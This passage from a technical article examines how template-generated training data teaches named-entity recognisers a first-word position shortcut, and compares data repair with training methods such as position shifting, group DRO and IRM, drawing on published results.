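Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) followed a similar procedure to build *JAMP*, a Japanese dataset about inferences involving time. They filled templates with verbs and nouns from a dictionary that lists which nouns go with which verbs. As they generated examples, they applied Gardner and colleagues' statistical test to each word and changed the vocabulary and templates when a word predicted the answer. They also generated the same number of problems for each combination of template and answer. In a sample of 100,000 training examples, only one word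 still predicted the answer, and only slightly, whereas many words did in an older English dataset on the same subject. The test covered words but not their positions, and the task was to judge pairs of sentences.

They discarded about 40% of their automatically generated test sentences as unnatural, including one in which Charlie sucked ink. A developer who freely combines verbs and names to train a recogniser should expect to discard a similar share.

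Comparing the proportions with those in real text is more informative than a significance test for deciding when to stop. With thousands of generated sentences, even a harmless difference between positions is statistically significant.

The table of counts usually shows what to change next. If "Yesterday" is the only opening, a model can learn that a person's name comes first, or second after "Yesterday". Openings of different lengths prevent this. "In May" moves the name to third position, and "According to the report," moves it to sixth. The dataset also needs longer sentences, because a five-word sentence cannot have a name in tenth position.

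Sentences without entities teach the model to leave ordinary first words unmarked, but too many of them can reduce recall. In Brundage's experiment, the recogniser missed an identifier in 3.39% of the real test documents when none of the synthetic notes contained identifiers, and in 3.09% when all of them did. The difference is small, about 11 documents in 3,750, so it supports including a moderate share of sentences without entities, but not a precise figure.

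Removing near-duplicates needs care, because the usual filters compare words. In *LentEx*, for example, Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 10,000 texts in 100 combinations of text type and entity type, such as sports commentary paired with the name of the sport. To keep the training data varied, they filtered out examples with a Rouge-L score above 0.5. Rouge-L scores two texts from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words they share, allowing gaps.

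In the running example, this filter would do the opposite of what the developer wants. "Maria works at Lufthansa" and "Ahmed lives in Oslo" share no words, so they score 0 and both stay, even though both start with a person. "Maria welcomed Ahmed" and "Lufthansa welcomed Ahmed" share two of their three words, so they score 0.67. The filter would remove one of them, losing the contrast between a person and an organisation in first position. It is safer to compare only sentences with the same sequence of tags and limit how many sentences each template contributes.

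The filter makes more sense for Bodhwani and colleagues' own task, which is to infer entities that the text does not mention, such as the industry a passage is about. Unlike the entities in NER, these have no position in the text. Their model's scores stopped improving after about 6,000 examples. In a manual check of 2,000 examples, 91.5% of the labels were correct, since labels are exact only when a program inserts the entity itself.

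### Matching real text instead of making positions uniform

A developer could keep adding templates until a person is equally likely in every position. Schwartz and Stanovsky use the "exclusive or" function, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, to illustrate the problem with complete balance. Neither input predicts the result alone, but the pair determines it. Balancing the pairs too would require adding each one again with the opposite result, and no model could then learn the function. For a recogniser, this would be equivalent to labelling "Maria" as O in half of the sentences that contain the name.

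Balancing position alone is less drastic, but it still misrepresents real text. Ben Amor and colleagues found that people's names in CoNLL-2003 cluster near the start of the sentence, so a recogniser for similar news can reasonably treat position as weak evidence. Matching how often a person's name opens a sentence in the text the recogniser will process is better than making positions uniform. Labelling 200 real sentences is enough for a rough estimate. If 20 of them open with a person's name, the true rate is probably between 7% and 15%.

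Matching that rate alone can create a new problem. In the email archive described earlier, one sentence in ten opens with a person and half of the sentences contain one name. Suppose the developer uses the eleven templates, cuts the combined share of the five that open with a person to 10%, and divides the rest equally among the other six. P(PER | first) is now 0.10, as in the archive. But most of the other six templates are short and have a person later, so P(PER | not first) is 0.24. The model could learn that a first word is unlikely to be a person.

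In the archive, the relationship is reversed. If its sentences average 13 tokens, a token after the first is a person only about 3% of the time (0.4 names spread over 12 tokens). To match the archive, the developer must also reproduce its sentence length and number of names per sentence, mainly by adding longer sentences and sentences without people.

Recent evidence from another task supports copying the statistics of real text. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) generated social workers' notes in two ways. In the first method, a local model extracted facts from about 63,000 real notes, and a program measured how often those facts occurred, co-occurred and changed over time. The program then sampled new sets of facts from these statistics, and GPT-5.2 wrote notes from them, using some redacted real notes as style examples. In the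 second, GPT-5.2 wrote notes from a one-line description.

They trained classifiers to identify a client's most urgent need and tested them on 6,254 real notes. Relative to the score of a classifier trained on real notes, the one trained on notes generated from the measured statistics reached 83%, and the one trained on directly prompted notes reached 51%. However, the statistics-based classifier had about twelve times as much training data as the directly prompted one. When both had 162 notes, its advantage shrank to five percentage points on this measure. The methods also differed in more than their statistics, since only one used examples of real style. The result supports planning the content from real data, but it doesn't show which part of the plan helped, and the task didn't require locating names.

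Even this carefully made synthetic dataset missed much of the original data. By one measure, the synthetic clients covered 4.3% of the real clients who had several notes, while an equally large random sample of real clients covered 18.6%.

### Templates written by a language model

Writing hundreds of natural templates by hand takes time, so developers increasingly use language models to write them. The model writes placeholders where names belong, and a local program fills them, as in Brundage's study. Brundage's program also rejected any output that contained identifier-like text outside a placeholder. Without such a check, the model might write a made-up vet's name directly into a template, and that name would enter the training data tagged O.

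*On Building Augmented Datasets*, a practitioner's account from 2025, describes how repetitive generated text can be. The author needed hospital notes to train a recogniser to find patients' identifiers. A model with 7 billion parameters kept producing variations on a doctor discussing a treatment plan with nursing staff, and models with 72 billion were also disappointing. The author then switched to GPT-4 and varied the prompts. Each prompt specified a random combination of identifier types and included one of 3,200 existing texts whose phrases and rhythm the model had to borrow. About 9,000 notes cost 30 to 40 dollars.

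The recogniser's F1 rose from 40% to 75% over eight rounds of changes. The author doesn't separate the effect of the added variety from that of the other changes, and never measured how diverse the notes were. In an earlier project by the same author, a classifier trained on 600 real radiology reports reached 95% accuracy, but one trained on 1,200 synthetic reports never exceeded 65% on real ones, even though each synthetic report looked convincing.

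Sentence structure tends to repeat even when the wording does not. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, looked for sequences of six parts of speech that recur across a collection of texts. On average, 95% of language models' summaries of film reviews contained at least one such sequence, compared with 38% of human summaries. When OLMo-7B followed instructions from a synthetic-data project, the figure was 99.1%. Developers often change the sampling settings to get more variety, but the figure for film summaries stayed between about 96% and 98% across the settings tested.

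Longer texts have more chances to contain a pattern, and adjusting for length narrows the gap for some models. The 2024 models OLMo-7B and GPT-4o both produced 0.041 patterns per word in the film summaries, close to the 0.040 in the human-written ones, while Llama-3-70B, also from 2024, produced 0.151. Lin, Nelson and colleagues measured another kind of repetition, in which a sentence has the same function as the one before it, such as recording a referral. This happened 13.6% of the time in GPT-5.2's notes and 20.9% of the time in real notes.

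For a recogniser, the position of the placeholders matters most. A model generating the text could vary every verb and still begin most notes with the patient's name. The developer can easily check for this before training by using the offsets to count how often each entity type opens a sentence.

The instructions can also create a pattern. Under the hospital-note prompt, GPT-4 had to use each placeholder exactly once, and Brundage's program required every placeholder in a template to be unique. A note made this way cannot mention the same person twice unless a later step adds the repetition.

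### What synthetic notes added in the veterinary study

Brundage tested how such data affect a recogniser, using 1,249 labelled real notes for training and another 3,750 for testing. The synthetic pool contained 10,382 notes, of which 2,978 had identifiers.

The table gives the results for each step of the experiment in which synthetic notes replaced real ones. They are averages over three runs of PetBERT, an encoder pretrained on veterinary text:

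| Share of synthetic notes | Documents with a missed identifier | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.64% | 0.847 |
| 50% | 4.16% | 0.843 |
| 75% | 4.69% | 0.830 |
| 90% | 5.34% | 0.817 |
| 95% | 5.45% | 0.820 |

Most of the loss was in recall, while precision stayed fairly stable.

When Brundage instead kept all the real notes and added the whole synthetic pool, the share of documents with a missed identifier fell from 6.32% to 4.02%, or about 86 fewer documents. PetBERT's F1 rose from 0.831 to 0.850, and two other encoders also improved. But the model made up to eight passes through the training data in each case. At 16 notes per batch, that allows about 630 updates for the real notes and about 5,800 for the combined set.

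To separate the two effects, Brundage gave every model 4,000 updates, repeating the real notes as often as necessary. The table compares these results with those from a new version of the experiment that used a fixed number of passes through the data. All figures are averages over five runs of PetBERT.

| Synthetic share | F1, fixed passes | Missed identifier, fixed passes | F1, 4,000 updates | Missed identifier, 4,000 updates |
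|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.830 | 3.81% | 0.886 | 3.50% |
| 50% | 0.866 | 3.55% | 0.895 | 3.43% |
| 90% | 0.890 | 3.49% | 0.865 | 3.44% |

Longer training on the real notes alone raised F1 from 0.830 to 0.886, close to the 0.890 achieved with the large synthetic set and a fixed number of passes over the data. With equal training, adding synthetic notes hardly changed the share of documents with a missed identifier, and training data that was 90% synthetic lowered F1. Brundage therefore attributes most of the gain to additional training.

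The repeat also casts doubt on the size of the original gain. With only real notes, the five runs averaged 3.81%, compared with 6.32% originally, although F1 was almost identical. Brundage attributes the lower figure to a different training regime, but both experiments used a fixed number of passes, so the difference is still puzzling. The improvement in the repeat, from 3.81% to 3.49%, is about 12 documents.

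Besides the differences described earlier, the synthetic notes with identifiers mentioned organisations more often than comparable real test notes, and places less often:

| Property | Real test notes | Synthetic notes |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a person | 76.7% | 100% |
| Contain an organisation | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| Contain a place | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Contain a date or time | 16.9% | 13.7% |
| Mention the same entity more than once | 14.7% | 0% |

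A real note without a person might contain only a date or a clinic, but the synthetic set had no such notes. Brundage suggests that these differences explain why synthetic notes could not replace real ones. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a corrected set of notes. The comparison is a good model for developers checking their own data, who could add a row for the share of sentences that open with a person.

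### A hundred real sentences

A small number of real examples can be more useful than a large synthetic set. Kamath and Vajjala (2025), in *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?*, tested this for 11 languages, including Tamil, Swahili, Yoruba and Danish. They gave language models ten labelled sentences at a time and asked for 20 new ones, then fine-tuned the encoder XLM-RoBERTa-large on the results. On average, 97% of GPT-4's sentences had a usable format, compared with 59.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.7% for Aya-Expanse-32B.

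The recognisers trained on existing datasets always did better than those trained on synthetic sentences. In some cases, 100 hand-labelled sentences gave better results than any amount of synthetic data. For several languages, scores levelled off after about 1,000 synthetic sentences, and for some they then fell. When a recogniser for a related language already existed, training it on synthetic sentences often lowered its score on the new language.

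GPT-4's sentences were still usually better than WikiANN, a dataset labelled automatically using Wikipedia links. They are therefore a reasonable starting point when neither a language nor any close relative has labelled data. The tests covered only three or four entity types, and the models that generated the sentences date from 2024.

In the running example, real sentences would also provide counterexamples to the position cue. A hundred sentences from the email archive would include about 90 that do not open with a person. If the hundred were added to the original 5,000, these counterexamples would make up 1.8% of the data. In Warstadt and colleagues' sentence-classification tests, models pretrained on a billion words stopped relying on a surface cue when 0.1% to 0.3% of the examples contradicted it. A recogniser may need more, but labelling a hundred sentences to find out takes little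 work.

### Variety in data for detecting personal information

Developers of personal-data detectors have produced some of the largest synthetic datasets, but their tools do not always work well on unfamiliar text. In *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, Singh and Narayanan (2025) tested Presidio and two popular downloadable models, Piiranha and StarPII. They collected 16 types of personal information from several countries and used GPT-4o-mini to generate about 17,000 texts containing them. Some texts named the type of information, as in "Zip Code 209011", and others gave only the value.

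Across all the tests, the tools found no personal information in 28% of cases. On the most straightforward texts, they failed more often when the type was not named:

| Tool | Found nothing, type named | Found nothing, type not named |
|---|---|---|
| Piiranha | 22% | 39% |
| Presidio | 3% | 12% |
| StarPII | 54% | 91% |

StarPII's developers trained it to find personal information in program code, so ordinary prose is an unfair test of it, though people may well use it that way. The generated texts may also differ in more than the missing type word. Still, this is the pattern to expect from detectors that rely on a few telling words, which is a reason to include training sentences where the same value appears with and without those words.

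Singh and Narayanan also report that the tools gave the wrong type in 67% of cases. Some of these errors probably occurred because a tool had no label for the correct type. For instance, the tools often labelled Indian payment IDs as email addresses.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-PII dataset is more varied than most. In *Nemotron PII*, Steier, Manoel and colleagues (2025) describe 100,000 synthetic records, including forms, logs and emails as well as prose, with more than 55 types of personal information from over 50 industries. They started with structured templates whose fields followed real-world distributions, then used language models to add free text. They drew the people in the records from a collection of invented personas that reflects real demographic and geographic patterns.

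The resulting detector still did best on the kind of data it was trained on. According to NVIDIA's model card, *GLiNER-PII* (2025), it scored an F1 of 0.87 on Nemotron-PII, 0.70 on a dataset from Argilla and 0.64 on one from AI4Privacy. Different labelling rules could explain some of the gap. The Nemotron-PII score may also be too high, because the detector may have been trained on test records. The card lists about 100,000 training records, but Steier and colleagues had set aside half of the 100,000 for testing.

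None of these projects, including the veterinary notes, the 11 languages, the test of downloadable detectors and Nemotron-PII, reports recall by position or how often a person's name begins a sentence in its training data. Their varied texts probably weaken the position cue, but nobody has measured by how much. The repaired templates are also untested. A developer could test them by training the same encoder on the four, eight and eleven templates, with equal numbers of sentences and updates, and comparing recall on real text for names that begin a sentence and names that come later.

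## Changing the training instead of the data

When developers can't rewrite the templates, for instance because they bought the finished sentences from a supplier, they can change how the recogniser trains instead. Some methods alter the position numbers, some weaken the names, and others give more weight to examples that contradict a cue. The original four templates are hard for all these methods because no sentence in the data contradicts the first-word rule.

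### Shifting the position numbers

Besides measuring position bias, Ben Amor and colleagues tested two ways to reduce it. The first, random position shifting, changes the numbers that select BERT's position embeddings:

1. Leave the start marker at 0.
2. Draw a random number r for the first word, between the length of the input and 512 (BERT's maximum) minus that length.
3. Number the remaining tokens upwards from r.

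With its start marker and closing separator, "Maria flew to Oslo." has seven tokens, so r lies between 7 and 505. If r is 100, "Maria" gets P[100] and "flew" gets P[101]. In another sentence, P[100] may belong to a verb or a full stop. No first word gets P[1] during training, so the model can't learn to use P[1] to find people.

However, "Maria" is still the first word after the start marker. When the model processes "flew", an attention head that looks one place to the left finds "Maria", but when it processes "Maria", the head finds nothing because place 99 is empty. That gap identifies the first word as reliably as P[1] did. If "Yesterday" came first, it would have the same gap before it, so the model could still tag it as a person.

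Earlier versions of the method have the same limit. *SHAPE* (2021) adds one random offset to every position number in a sequence during training and none afterwards, which takes no extra computation. *CAPE* (2021) uses a random shift to stop models from learning false links between content and position. The shift hides absolute positions but preserves the relations between tokens, including which token is next to the start. *SeqPE* (2025) points out that shifting every token equally changes nothing under rotary encodings. Ben Amor and colleagues' version would have an effect there because it does not shift the marker, but they tested it only on BERT with absolute positions.

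### Joining sentences in random order

Their second method, context perturbation, puts several sentences into one input:

1. Divide each training batch into sets of sentences that fit into 512 tokens together.
2. Join the n sentences of a set, with separators between them, in n different random orders.

Each sentence then appears in several places and after different text. The number of inputs in the batch stays the same, but each input is much longer. The batch size in these experiments is sixteen, and sixteen template sentences fit easily into one set, so the model would process about sixteen times as many tokens per batch.

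Suppose "Maria flew to Oslo." follows "Ahmed joined Lufthansa last year." in one input. "Maria" is now in position 8, so a model that marks only the first word of the input misses it and is penalised in training. But every person's name still follows either the start marker or a separator. A model can learn to mark whatever word comes after either one as a person, and it would still mark "Yesterday". Leaving out the separators would not help, since a full stop would then precede every person's name except the first.

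The table gives BERT's F1 with each method. The later copies come from the test that repeats a sentence up to ten times in one input.

| Training | CoNLL-2003, sentence on its own | CoNLL-2003, fifth copy | CoNLL-2003, tenth copy | OntoNotes, tenth copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.66 | 89.04 | 88.35 | 81.76 |
| Shifted numbers | 90.91 | 90.23 | 89.64 | 81.42 |
| Joined sentences | 90.88 | 90.20 | 90.0 | 81.46 |

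On CoNLL-2003, both methods helped more with people, whose positions are heavily skewed, than with miscellaneous names. On OntoNotes, the small losses are within the variation between training runs, but precision for people fell with both methods and only shifting improved recall. Ben Amor and colleagues found no clear reason for this. Joining also helped on a related task, labelling parts of speech in tweets, raising the score at the tenth copy from 74.4 to 78.12.

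These gains are for names that come late in a long input. In every copy, each name keeps its place within its own sentence, so the test doesn't measure what happens when "Yesterday" is added before "Maria" at the start of a sentence. CoNLL-2003 also contains many sentences that open with something other than a person, which gives the model examples that neither method can add to the templates.

### Weakening the names

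The best-tested training changes for NER address the opposite fault, in which the model relies on names and ignores context. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, collected 5,275 Wikipedia sentences in which a name suggests one entity type but the nearby words show another. In one, "Obama" is a Japanese city. BERT-large, fine-tuned on CoNLL-2003, scored an F1 of 92.8 on the ordinary test set but 75.6 on these sentences. It scored 98.6 on a control set with the same names in their expected roles.

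They tried three changes to the training:

- **Masking** adds copies of training sentences in which a mask token replaces a name, so the model has to work out the type from the context.
- **Freezing** keeps the lower half of BERT as pretraining left it, to preserve its habit of predicting words from context.
- **Adversarial noise** picks a wrong type for a name with a probability of 0.8, then adds a vector for that change, such as "place to person", to the name's input. The vector learns to make the name resemble the wrong type, while the recogniser learns to give the right tag anyway.

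| Training of BERT-large | CoNLL-2003 test set | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 75.6 |
| Masking | 92.9 | 82.9 |
| Freezing | 92.7 | 83.1 |
| Noise | 92.7 | 86.1 |
| All three | 92.8 | 89.7 |

In a harder test, Ghaddar and colleagues shuffled the names in the CoNLL-2003 test set without regard to type, so a place name might replace a person's name. BERT-large scored 25.46 with ordinary training, 31.99 with noise, 34.09 with noise and masking, and 38.62 with all three methods. The scores stay low partly because the context often doesn't determine the type. In the trained model, fewer attention heads in the top layers attended to the name, which is consistent with the model using context more.

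Masking and noise, applied to the four templates exactly as published, would not change any person's name. Both methods change a name only if three non-entity words come directly before or after it. "Maria" has no words before it and at most two between it and the next entity.

Dropping that condition could make the recogniser worse. A masked copy of "Maria flew to Oslo" contains no information about the name, but its first token is still tagged PER. The copy therefore teaches the model that whatever comes first, or before "flew", is a person. Noise would have a similar effect. In the simple classifier from an earlier section, a name signal twice as strong as the position signal gave "Maria" in second place a probability of 0.92. If noise halved the name signal, the probability would fall to 0.38 and the classifier would miss the name.

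Freezing carries less of this risk, because it doesn't remove information about names and may protect what the lower layers learned in pretraining. But those layers also contain the position embeddings. No published work has tested any of the three methods on template data.

Methods for relation extraction, the task of deciding how two entities in a sentence are connected, mostly treat entity names as the shortcut and try to reduce the model's reliance on them. *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (2025) describes earlier work that masked names or replaced them with similar ones, and *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (2025) combines changes to the data and the training for the same purpose. Anyone borrowing such a method for a template-trained recogniser should first check whether the model relies on names or on word position.

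### Giving more weight to the worst group

Group-robust training works for any cue the developer can label. The best-known method is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which sorts the training examples into groups by their correct label and by whether the cue is present. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group has little influence. Group DRO computes each group's error separately and gradually increases the weight of groups with high error. Strong weight decay keeps the model from memorising the small groups.

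For the position cue, there are four groups of tokens:

| Group | Original four templates | Eight templates |
|---|---|---|
| People in first place | 4 | 4 |
| People in later places | 0 | 3 |
| Other tokens in first place | 0 | 4 |
| Other tokens in later places | 17 | 27 |

The first-word rule fails on the second and third groups, but both are empty in the original templates. The rule is right about every token in the other two groups, so the worst group's error is zero and group DRO has no errors to give more weight to. With the eight repaired templates, the rule gets seven tokens wrong, and group DRO can raise their weight.

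Methods that find the counterexamples automatically have the same problem. Just Train Twice, for example, trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. A first model trained on the four templates gets every example right, so there are no errors to give more weight to.

According to *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021), group DRO can also fail when a group mixes examples that contradict one correlation with examples that support another. If a developer put all sentences with an opening adverb into one group, giving that group more weight could teach the model that the first word is never a person.

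Retraining only the model's last layer takes less computation. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) trains the whole model normally, then retrains the last layer on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. On two image datasets, this matched group DRO even when the initial training included no examples that contradicted the cue. The network had evidently still learned the right features, but the last layer had given them too little weight.

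In a recogniser, this would mean keeping the encoder and retraining only the matrix W, which turns each token's vector into tag scores. The balanced set could come from real text. In the email archive described earlier, a hundred sentences would contain about 10 people's names as first words, 40 names in later positions and 90 other first words. The smallest group limits a balanced set to 10 tokens of each of the four kinds, or 40 in all. The method also depends on what the encoder still represents after training on templates. On a dataset of online comments, a base model trained only on examples that fitted the shortcut had 8.4% accuracy on its worst group.

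### Looking for cues that stay the same across environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs no labels for the cue. It needs training data from at least two environments, which are sources or subsets where the cue predicts the label with different reliability. It minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ + λ (dRₑ/dw)²]

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies all of the model's scores. Training fixes w at 1. The derivative measures whether larger or smaller scores would reduce the loss in that environment, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

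A small calculation shows why this discourages unstable cues. Suppose a classifier uses only one cue, which agrees with a two-way label with probability p, and gives the indicated label a score of s. The derivative is s(σ(s) − p), where σ(s) is the classifier's confidence. If p is 0.7 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, a confidence of 0.8 is too high for the first and too low for the second, so the derivatives are 0.14 and −0.14. Both are zero only when s = 0, which means the classifier ignores the cue.

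If each of the four templates is an environment, position agrees with the label "person or not" with probability 1 in all of them. The derivative is s(σ(s) − 1), which has a size of 0.28 at s = 1.39 but less than 0.001 at s = 10. Position is perfectly stable across the templates, so a classifier that relies heavily on it incurs almost no penalty.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on text classification. They trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen DistilBERT encoder, using book reviews, news articles and film plots. In one version, they inserted a token that matched the correct label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, the token always indicated a wrong label. On film plots, test accuracy was 14.7% with ordinary training and 72.8% with IRM.

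Across three datasets and three ways of creating the shortcut, IRM improved performance on reversed data by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data where the shortcut still worked, IRM lowered performance by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The gains tended to be larger when the environments differed more, and when they did not differ, IRM behaved like ordinary training.

They also tested names as shortcuts by inserting "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% on reviews where the actor's name suggested the wrong label, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on unaltered reviews.

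The results are strong evidence that IRM can remove a text shortcut if someone builds suitable environments. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies that used natural divisions, such as the genres of a sentence-pair dataset, found little benefit. They also left full fine-tuning of the encoder, the usual way to train a recogniser, to future work.

A developer could treat the template sentences as one environment and labelled real text as another. In the email archive, the first word names a person in only one sentence in ten, so the cue's reliability would differ sharply between the two. But a hundred real sentences would make a very small environment, since each environment in Grunenwald and colleagues' test on natural biographies had at least 1,000 examples.

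### How correction methods compare on small datasets

Most methods look best in the papers that introduce them. Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five methods under harsh conditions, though on images, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Eight of their nine training sets had 800 images and a cue that held for 98% of at least one class, which left only eight images in each of the smallest groups.

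The table shows how much average group accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the four groups) changed when the methods received correct group labels.

| Method | What it changes | Average gain, in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | final classifier | 4.2 | −1.2 to 10.2 |
| Group DRO | weights of the groups | 6.6 | 0.3 to 17.3 |
| P-ClArC | removes the cue's direction from internal vectors | 10.6 | 0.9 to 27.5 |
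| RR-ClArC | penalises sensitivity to that direction | 14.3 | −0.3 to 28.5 |
| CFKD | adds edited images to the training data | 19.4 | 0 to 43.4 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets, and it works by repairing the training data. A generator edits each image until the model changes its answer, and a teacher checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. For a recogniser, the equivalent would be to add "Yesterday Maria flew to Oslo" with the correct tags.

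CFKD is also the only one of the five methods that can work when the cue perfectly predicts the class. Group DRO and last-layer retraining need examples in every group. The two ClArC methods need a class that occurs both with and without the cue to find the cue's direction. Position is a perfect cue in the four templates, because people occur only in first place and everything else only in later places.

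CFKD had an advantage in the comparison because its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a model trained on balanced data. CFKD also needed the most computation. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it reused images the model had usually already learned, leaving few errors to correct. Group DRO often took several hundred passes through the data.

Choosing settings was also difficult because the smallest groups in most validation sets had only two images, and models that did well in validation sometimes did poorly in the final test. A developer who tries any of these methods on a recogniser will need many validation sentences that do not begin with a person's name. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) also notes that existing methods struggle when very few training examples lack the misleading cue.

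### Changing the training objective of a language model

Developers who use a large language model as a recogniser can also choose between training objectives. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three objectives on Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce correct answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also use examples of bad answers.

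One of their nine datasets had a position cue, in which correct answers came only from the last 70% of a passage. The table gives the average accuracy when 10% or 90% of the training data had this pattern.

| Objective | 10% of the data | 90% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.439 | 0.320 |
| DPO | 0.305 | 0.301 |
| KTO | 0.302 | 0.290 |

The score for supervised fine-tuning fell by far the most but was still the highest. Using a larger model helped little, since the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.452 to 0.344. On arithmetic problems, the two preference methods scored higher than supervised fine-tuning at both levels. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no objective is best for every task.

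Preference training wouldn't remove the first-word rule from the template data either. A developer could pair each correctly tagged sentence with a wrongly tagged one, but every correct version would still mark the first word as a person.

### Cost, prior knowledge and measured gain

The gains below come from different tasks and measures, so their sizes can't be compared. The changed-data row refers to Ko and colleagues' question-answering experiment, where cutting passages to their first sentence removed the link between position and answer.

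| Change | What the developer needs | Main cost | Measured gain | On the original four templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted position numbers | a model with position numbers | almost none | 1.3 F1 points at the tenth copy on CoNLL-2003, none on OntoNotes | removes P[1] but not the gap before the first word |
| Joined sentences | nothing further | much longer inputs | 1.7 F1 points at the tenth copy on CoNLL-2003, none on OntoNotes | names still follow a marker |
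| Masking, freezing and noise | evidence that the model relies on names | moderate | 14.1 F1 points on misleading names | could strengthen the position cue |
| Group DRO | a cue label for every example | many passes through the data | 6.6 points on average, on images | two groups are empty |
| Last-layer retraining | a small balanced set | a few passes | 4.2 points on average, on images | needs counterexamples from elsewhere |
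| IRM | sources in which the cue's reliability differs | tuning λ, some ordinary accuracy | 6.9 to 58.1 points on reversed text shortcuts | position is equally reliable in every template |
| Changed data | knowledge of the cue, or real text | writing or labelling | 43.7 F1 points in question answering | supplies the missing counterexamples |

Changing the training can work as well as changing the data when the shortcut solves only part of the task, as in Ko and colleagues' experiment. In the templates, however, the first-word rule labels every person correctly, so the model has nothing more to learn about recognising people.

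Repairing the data should therefore come first, even if that only means labelling a hundred real sentences. Shifting the position numbers is then easy to add because it works without cue labels, and it didn't lower BERT's score on ordinary sentences. Group DRO and IRM are worth trying when the developer has some counterexamples but can't collect enough to balance the data.
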